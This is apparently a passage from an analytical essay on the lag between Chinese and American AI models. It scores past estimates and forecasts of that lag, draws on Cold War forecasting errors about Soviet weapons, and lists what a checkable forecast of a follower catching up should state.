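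| Evaluator | Earlier lag | Later lag | Error from assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 3.4 months (June 2026) | About 6 months too late |
| AISI, cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (2026) | 2 to 3 months too late |
| Epoch AI, general | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | 1 month too early |
| CAISI, general | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) | 2 months too late |
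| Raschka, on release | 95 days (July 2026) | 64 days (November 2026) | 1 month too late |

Four of the five errors are in the same direction, but they are not independent, since all the evaluators tested models from the same few Chinese companies. The result also depends on the starting date. The first row begins with DeepSeek V3, when the lag on that index was at its longest. DeepSeek R1 came a month later, and *How far behind are open models?* identifies it as the point when the gap was smallest. A forecaster who assumed in January 2025 that the lag would stay that small would have been too early. Raschka's release-day figures for four leading models do not show a steady decline. They are 71 days in July 2024, 130 in January 2025, 95 in July 2026 and 64 in November 2026.

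### Scoring what people said

Older statements about the lag tend to be too vague to score, and the more specific ones are recent. The German broadcaster DW, for example, wrote in 2026 that China had gone from "up to five years behind" to a few months behind, but it didn't say who had made the five-year estimate or when.

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). His estimate was somewhat too high at the time. AISI found that Chinese models released that spring were 4 to 7 months behind, which overlaps only the bottom of his range.

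Taken as a forecast, Amodei's statement implied that China would match the best American models of May between November 2026 and May 2027. In September, researchers at Anthropic, Amodei's company, wrote that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as the example. If so, China caught up at least two months earlier than his statement implied. But Epoch's lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with the proprietary models of about February to April, so it may not have fully matched Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had a reason to stress what GLM-5.3 could do, because it competes with Z.ai and was arguing that the model lacked proper safeguards.

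Axios pointed out that Kimi K3 appeared only ten weeks after Amodei spoke. This was weak evidence against his claim, which was about cyber capabilities, an area where Kimi K3 did badly.

News coverage of Kimi K3 erred in the other direction. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared a match in its headline the day after Moonshot announced the model. The article itself said, more carefully, that the American lead of 6 to 12 months "may have collapsed far faster than expected". The lead had shrunk, but Raschka's index still showed Kimi K3 trailing by 95 days when it became available to download.

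In August, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department that Chinese models were potentially only three to six months behind (Khanna 2026). His estimate was about right, since Raschka put Kimi K3 just over three months behind and CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind. Khanna was estimating the current lag, which was easier than forecasting one because both measurements could already be made.

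Dborin forecast in *Prediction*, a blog post for the AI company Doubleword, that someone would release a frontier open-source model on 3 December 2026. The forecast was too early, since the best open-weight model on that date was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was even further behind.

However, Dborin's forecast could also count as slightly too late. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the main Artificial Analysis index in October. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, and only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. If second place counts as the frontier, an open-weight model reached it on 4 November, 29 days before the predicted date. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends on the definition of "frontier", as the accuracy of the June 1953 hydrogen bomb forecast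 depended on the definition of "full scale".

The statements that can be scored are too few and too recent to show a bias in either direction. The largest errors came from assuming that a long lag would last, but headlines announcing that followers had caught up were also wrong.

### Forecasts still open

Some observers expect the lag to grow again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, about three times Raschka's latest figure. The reasons were export controls on chips, China's still-maturing alternatives to American chips, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. This forecast will be hard to prove wrong because "up to" sets only a maximum and the headline gives no date.

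*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that China is not bound to catch up. It says the long-run outcome depends more on economics than on ability, since companies need revenue from AI to pay for further investment. It also expects proprietary developers to gain an advantage that open ones can't easily copy, by training models continuously on feedback from their users. If so, the lag should be longest in the products that people use most, and general benchmarks may not show it.

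An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of businesses' queries. That could happen even if the best open model were still months behind, because most office work does not need the best model available.

### A moving leader hides the follower's own speed

A small lag behind an advancing leader does not show how fast the follower would progress alone. Suppose a follower reproduces each of the leader's advances three months later. Its scores rise as fast as the leader's. If the leader stopped, the follower would catch up three months later, and its progress would then depend on its own research. Today's lag would be three months whether the follower could do original research as fast as the leader or only a tenth as fast.

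Chinese developers seem to get some of their speed from following. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits the model to a laboratory that was good at scaling up known methods with far fewer resources than its American rivals. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model was so much weaker at hacking. American companies try to stop their models from helping with attacks, so a follower learning from their outputs would find fewer useful examples. If so, the longer lag in cybersecurity would better show what the follower can do with less help, though other explanations are possible, such as Moonshot having given the subject a low priority.

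The difference in computing power also suggests that a Chinese developer would progress more slowly on its own, since original research requires many failed experiments that a follower can skip. But no one has observed a Chinese developer working without an American leader ahead of it. A developer that now saves money by copying might spend more on its own ideas if it had nothing to copy.

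## What the record implies for estimating when an AI follower would catch up

People draw conflicting lessons for AI from this record. Some would shorten estimates of how long a follower needs to catch up, because leaders tend to underrate followers. Others would distrust warnings that a rival is close, because the people who issue them often benefit from them. Skeptics would take little from the record, because the cases are few and AI is not much like a bomb or a rocket.

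### Should forecasters shorten their estimates?

The argument for shorter estimates draws mainly on the Soviet atomic bomb:

1. A follower knows that the technology works.
2. It can steal or copy some of the leader's work.
3. Its government can concentrate money, people and equipment on the project.
4. Forecasters in the leading country give these advantages too little weight.
5. Their dates therefore tend to be too late, and anyone who uses them should move them earlier.

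Chinese AI developers know that the technology works, and they can copy it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and using those outputs to train their own, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic isn't neutral, since it sells some of the American models, but it cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called this kind of distillation a "back door" on which the country's developers depend.

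It is less clear that China will concentrate its resources as Stalin did. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals of computing power matter less than whether China can give one developer enough of it. By the paper's estimate, China has enough chips to match a training run that uses about 100,000, and might keep up as American clusters grow to several times that size. If current trends continue, however, a frontier model in 2030 will need millions of chips. In spring 2026, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reported that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralize the country's computing power.

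Followers also have handicaps that the argument leaves out. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American developers had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Epoch AI found that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In July 2025, another think tank, CNAS (2025), expected the gap in capabilities to widen because computing power also helps developers make the discoveries that improve their next models. Most measured lags have shrunk since then, though the forecast assumed that export controls would increasingly hinder China.

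The weakest premise is that forecasters still overlook the follower's advantages. In 1948 the CIA gave almost no weight to espionage or German help, but distillation and smuggled chips are now among the most discussed subjects in AI policy. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected Chinese developers to be three to six months behind, and explained how it had allowed for American export controls and their loopholes. Shortening that forecast because of the loopholes would count them twice.

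Two older statements about AI were also wrong, in opposite directions. In the first half of 2024, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that China was at least two years behind in generative AI (Fortune, 2024). If China had progressed at the leader's pace, it would have matched the American models of that time in 2026 at the earliest. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, so Tsai's estimate was too long by more than a year. Tsai runs a Chinese company, so the leading country's low opinion of its rivals cannot explain the mistake.

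In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year. Chinese models did not catch up on Epoch AI's index, where GPT-5.2 scored 152 that December and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 145. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed on that index by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven.

The two forecasts had different targets. Tsai's statement implied a date for matching the models of 2024, while RAND's forecast was about matching whatever the Americans had by the end of 2025. A follower can match each of the leader's past models early and still never catch up if the leader keeps improving.

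### Should they distrust alarm?

One reason to distrust warnings that a rival is catching up is that companies and government agencies can gain money or influence when a rival seems close. Outsiders often can't check these warnings, because the evidence is secret or concerns the rival's plans. Some of the most influential warnings, including the missile gap, were false. A forecaster should therefore discount claims that a follower is about to catch up, especially when the people making them are asking for something.

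The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'" supports this with the examples of Leo Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg. Szilard pressed for an American atomic bomb because he feared a German one. Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the late 1950s and believed the Soviets were far ahead in missiles. Both later called their part in these efforts the greatest mistake of their lives.

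Neither man fits the argument about motives very well, since both were sincerely afraid and had little to gain. Their stories are better evidence that able people can believe a false alarm when they can't see what the rival is doing. Szilard wasn't always too pessimistic, since his 1945 forecast put the Soviet bomb two years later than it actually came. The article concludes that the scientists were right to push for the bomb given how little they knew in 1942. It advises collecting better intelligence before joining a race, which is more useful than a rule that alarms are usually false.

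The Air Force during the missile gap is a better example of self-interest, and some AI companies have behaved similarly. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022. A group funded by Meta used the race with China to argue against state regulation of AI.

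But not all commercial interests favor alarm. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, called export controls "misguided". When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could suit a company that is already ahead. Transformer also has a relevant tie, since its main funder supported some of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's China policy.

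A claim can be true even if its source has a motive for making it. In July 2026 Anthropic asked for tighter export controls and warned that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Tighter controls would hurt its competitors, but most independent measurements also showed the lag shrinking. Outsiders who can test the models themselves have little need to guess at anyone's motives.

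Claims about what China intends warrant more distrust. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were aiming to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and government offices, rather than to build AGI. Transformer notes that the government's main AI plan does not mention AGI, although the five-year plan of March 2026 includes exploring ways to develop it. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. A warning that "China" is racing toward AGI may therefore be true of a company but not of the government, which has far more resources.

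### How much AI resembles the earlier cases

One reason to doubt that the record applies to AI is its small size. Only 12 of the main historical forecasts have a ratio of predicted to actual wait, and historians studied many of them because they went badly wrong. Another reason is that most of the forecasts concern weapons. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

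These are good reasons not to treat the record as a statistical sample, but they are weaker reasons to ignore it, because a single case can reveal a mistake that forecasters might repeat. The relevance of that mistake to AI depends on whether its cause is also present there.

In the 1940s, American officials expected control of uranium to hold the Soviets back. Officials now hope that export controls on chips will hold China back in the same way. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei makes chips with only 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

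The uranium case shows that a small share of the world's supply may be enough for a first bomb, though not for a large stockpile. Similarly, a Chinese developer may have enough chips to train one excellent model while the country has too few to run it for everyone who wants it. Known supplies can also understate what a developer can use. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which the export controls do not cover.

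The comparison between uranium and chips is limited, because prospectors can find more uranium, but few factories can make advanced chips. A bomb also needs a fixed amount of material, while each generation of frontier models has needed more computing power than the last. A chip shortage could therefore still stop Chinese developers later, even though it has not so far.

Espionage could matter more for AI than it did for the bomb. Even with Klaus Fuchs's information, the Soviets had to find uranium and build reactors. A thief who stole a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could immediately run the model on available chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and warns that the leading developers are not on track to protect themselves against a government. Because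 a theft could reduce a wait of many months to almost nothing, a forecaster should estimate its probability separately.

The Soviet Union was also what intelligence officers call denied territory, where they had no agents on the ground. Michael Gordin writes in Asterisk that the CIA began training former Soviet citizens in 1949 and dropping them into the country by air. The Soviets arrested almost all of them immediately and shot them. The Americans distrusted the few who sent back information, because the Soviets might have turned them into double agents.

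Unreleased models are the closest equivalent in AI, because outsiders can't test them. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from publishing their best models. Outsiders could still test those models if the companies sold access. Without that access, analysts would have to work from chip supplies and rumors, much as the CIA worked from uranium supplies. They would also have to watch for bluffs. The Bulletin article cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI and lead others to chase abilities that nobody has.

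### Where AI is different

Public releases let AI forecasters correct their estimates often, which the analysts of 1948 could not do. The CIA learned that its date was wrong only when the Soviet bomb exploded. A forecaster who thinks China is a year behind can check that belief every time a Chinese company releases a model.

No single event would show that an AI follower had caught up. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races from indefinite ones, and they consider AI an indefinite race. A definite race has a clear finish line, and the winner can't lose afterward. In an indefinite race, such as the British and German competition to build battleships before the First World War, either side can overtake the other at any time, and what matters is their relative position along the way.

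An estimate of when an AI follower would catch up depends on the milestone chosen, and AI has dozens of plausible milestones, compared with two for the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In July 2026, for example, benchmark results suggested that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had caught up with its American rivals. It had appeared between 7 and 49 days after the three American models that scaling01 compared it with. Tests of its hacking ability, however, suggested that it was still far behind.

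China may not be aiming for the milestone American forecasters choose. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a strategy some observers call "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production, accept somewhat weaker models in the meantime, and try to lead in applying AI. If so, a forecast of when China will match the best American model could be far too early even if China's plan is working.

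Unlike bombs and rockets, AI can also speed up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. This could help the leader pull away, since it has the best models and the most chips to run them. But it could also help a follower that uses the leader's public models for its own research, as Anthropic says Chinese developers do.

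Faster progress also means that the same lag in months represents a larger gap in capability. The scaling01 article reports that the length of the software tasks AI can handle, which researchers call its time horizon, doubles about every four months. If the lag is *a* months and the doubling time is *d* months, the leader can handle tasks 2^(a/d) times as long as the follower can. With a four-month doubling time, a three-month lag means the leader can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long, a change that a forecaster who reported only the lag would miss.

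### Applying the historical errors to a 24-month estimate

A forecast in Anthropic's *2028* can show how much the historical errors matter. In the scenario Anthropic prefers, American companies release much better models in 2028 and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, 12 to 24 months later. The calculation below uses the longer figure.

If a 24-month forecast were wrong by the same proportion as a historical forecast, the actual wait would be 24 months divided by that historical forecast's ratio of predicted to actual wait.

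| If the error were the same as for | Ratio | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet hydrogen bomb, if Joe-4 counts (1953) | 6.0 | 4 months |
| First Soviet atomic bomb (1948) | 4.3 | 6 months |
| First Chinese atomic bomb (1963) | 1.5 | 16 months |
| First Soviet satellite (1955) | 1.1 | 22 months |
| Soviet jet medium bombers (1950) | 0.5 | 4 years |
| First Chinese ICBMs (about 1969) | 0.33 | 6 years |
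| Soviet Moon landing (1967) | None | Never |

The answer therefore ranges from four months to six years, or never. Without the three highest and three lowest of the 12 ratios, the range is still wide, at 16 to 40 months, or 16 to 48 months if only the two-stage bomb counts as a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

The sample is too small to show that the true average ratio differs from 1.0, so it gives little reason to correct the forecast by the average error instead. The correction would also depend on how the Cold War forecasts are scored, which could move the AI forecast by more than a year. If Joe-4 counts, the geometric mean of the ratios is 1.2, which shortens the forecast from 24 months to 20. If only the two-stage bomb counts, the mean is 1.0 and the forecast stays at 24 months. Using the analysts' earliest dates where they gave them lowers the two means to 0.9 and 0.7, which lengthens the forecast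 to 27 or 34 months.

An average correction would also miss the main uncertainty in this forecast. Anthropic's forecast of a 12 to 24 month lag depends on the US government tightening export controls and stopping distillation, both of which Anthropic wants. In its other scenario, the government does not act and Chinese models are only a few months behind in 2028. Measured lags in 2026 ranged from about two to eight months, so a 24-month lag would require at least a threefold increase. Whether the lag grows that much depends mostly on policy, chips and research, and the Soviet bomber forecasts contain no information about those.

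The historical errors are more useful for checking whether a forecaster is overconfident. Someone who predicts that an AI follower will catch up in 22 to 26 months is claiming much more accuracy than most of the intelligence agencies' forecasts achieved.

### If the leader stopped

Passing a leader that has stopped is a different milestone, and it became a practical concern in the fall of 2026. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejected a complete stop, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He proposed legal speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the development of its successors.

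In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the present lag matters less than how large the gap would be if the Americans slowed down. They distinguish Chinese capabilities that come from China's own chips, researchers and data from those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models.

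Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. Suppose American developers stop completely when the Chinese developer is three months behind, and it closes the gap in three months by copying. It could take the lead soon afterwards, but with nothing left to copy, it would need about 11 months to make the progress that the American company would have made in six. By this rough calculation, it would need about 14 months in total to build a lead equal to six months of American progress, or longer if it turned out to be much worse at original research.

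Herbert York's study of the hydrogen bomb is the nearest precedent. His case for holding back in 1950 depended on the United States getting enough warning, restarting quickly and outproducing its rival.

The production advantage seems to apply best to AI. Parrack puts the American advantage in total computing power at about nine to one, and argues that the United States could limit its research to about twice China's level and still extend its lead. Restarting after a pause might also be easier than in York's account, because a company would keep its researchers, chips and models, whereas the Americans of 1953 would still have had to invent the two-stage bomb.

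The comparison is weakest on warning time. In York's worst plausible history, Joe-4 gave the Americans 27 months' notice of the Soviet two-stage bomb. A Chinese developer three months behind would give much less notice, and it could keep its next model secret. A paused AI company would also still have valuable models to steal, whereas the Soviets could not have stolen a two-stage design that nobody had invented. York's study therefore supports slowing down with good security and close monitoring more than stopping and waiting for a surprise.

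### Gordin's lessons for AGI

Gordin wrote about the Soviet bomb partly to help people who forecast AGI, and he did not find the comparison encouraging. He thinks the Americans of the 1940s had the easier task, because they were watching one rival try to build one device that they already knew how to build themselves. AGI forecasters have to follow many organizations that keep secrets from one another, although the secrecy is corporate instead of military. They also lack a precise description of what they are predicting.

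His main advice, drawn from the vague "five years" estimates of the 1940s, is to ask what exactly a forecaster is estimating. If several AI experts all say "three years", a reader should check whether they mean the same event and have compatible reasons before taking comfort in their agreement.

Gordin also warns about estimates that stay the same as time passes. That warning applies to a forecast, repeated every year, that China will catch up in AI in six months, since it can't be right every time. But China could remain six months behind for years if both countries keep moving at the same speed, so an unchanging estimate of the current gap isn't necessarily wrong.

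Catching up with an existing AI model is easier to forecast than AGI, because the model shows that the task is possible and forecasters have something to test against. But many statements about the AI race combine the two problems. A prediction that China will have AGI in 2030 depends on when anyone can build it and how long China would take to follow. An error in either estimate makes the date wrong, and readers can't tell which estimate was wrong unless the forecaster gives both.

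### What a usable forecast must state

A forecaster should choose a milestone that other people can check, such as the release of a Chinese model that equals, on a named set of private tests, the best American model available to the public on 1 December 2026. "Matching the United States" is too vague. The forecaster should also specify whether the target stays fixed or moves with the leader, since Tsai's figure and RAND's differed in this respect.

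The forecast also needs a range of dates with probabilities, which Hillenkoetter's "remotely possible" date lacked. A forecaster could give the dates by which the follower has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of catching up. If the follower might give up or choose another goal, the forecaster should also state the chance that it won't have caught up by a certain year, which the Moon landing forecasts never did.

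Assumptions about the leader matter as much as those about the follower. The forecaster should state whether American companies will keep advancing, slow down or stop, whether they will keep selling access to their best models, how likely someone is to steal one, and which export controls will be in force. If a change in policy could lengthen the lag from a few months to two years, as Anthropic believes, a separate forecast for each policy is more informative than an average of the two.

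The forecaster should write down in advance what evidence would change the estimate. A Chinese government decision to pool computing power in one company, or a strong Chinese model trained without the outputs of American models, should shorten it. Repeated failures to train larger models on Chinese chips should lengthen it. The forecaster should pay particular attention to signs that the follower knows something the forecaster does not, like the Bitterfeld calcium and the Lop Nur test tower. If a Chinese company builds a data center far too large for its known supply of chips, the forecaster should first suspect that the supply estimate is too low.
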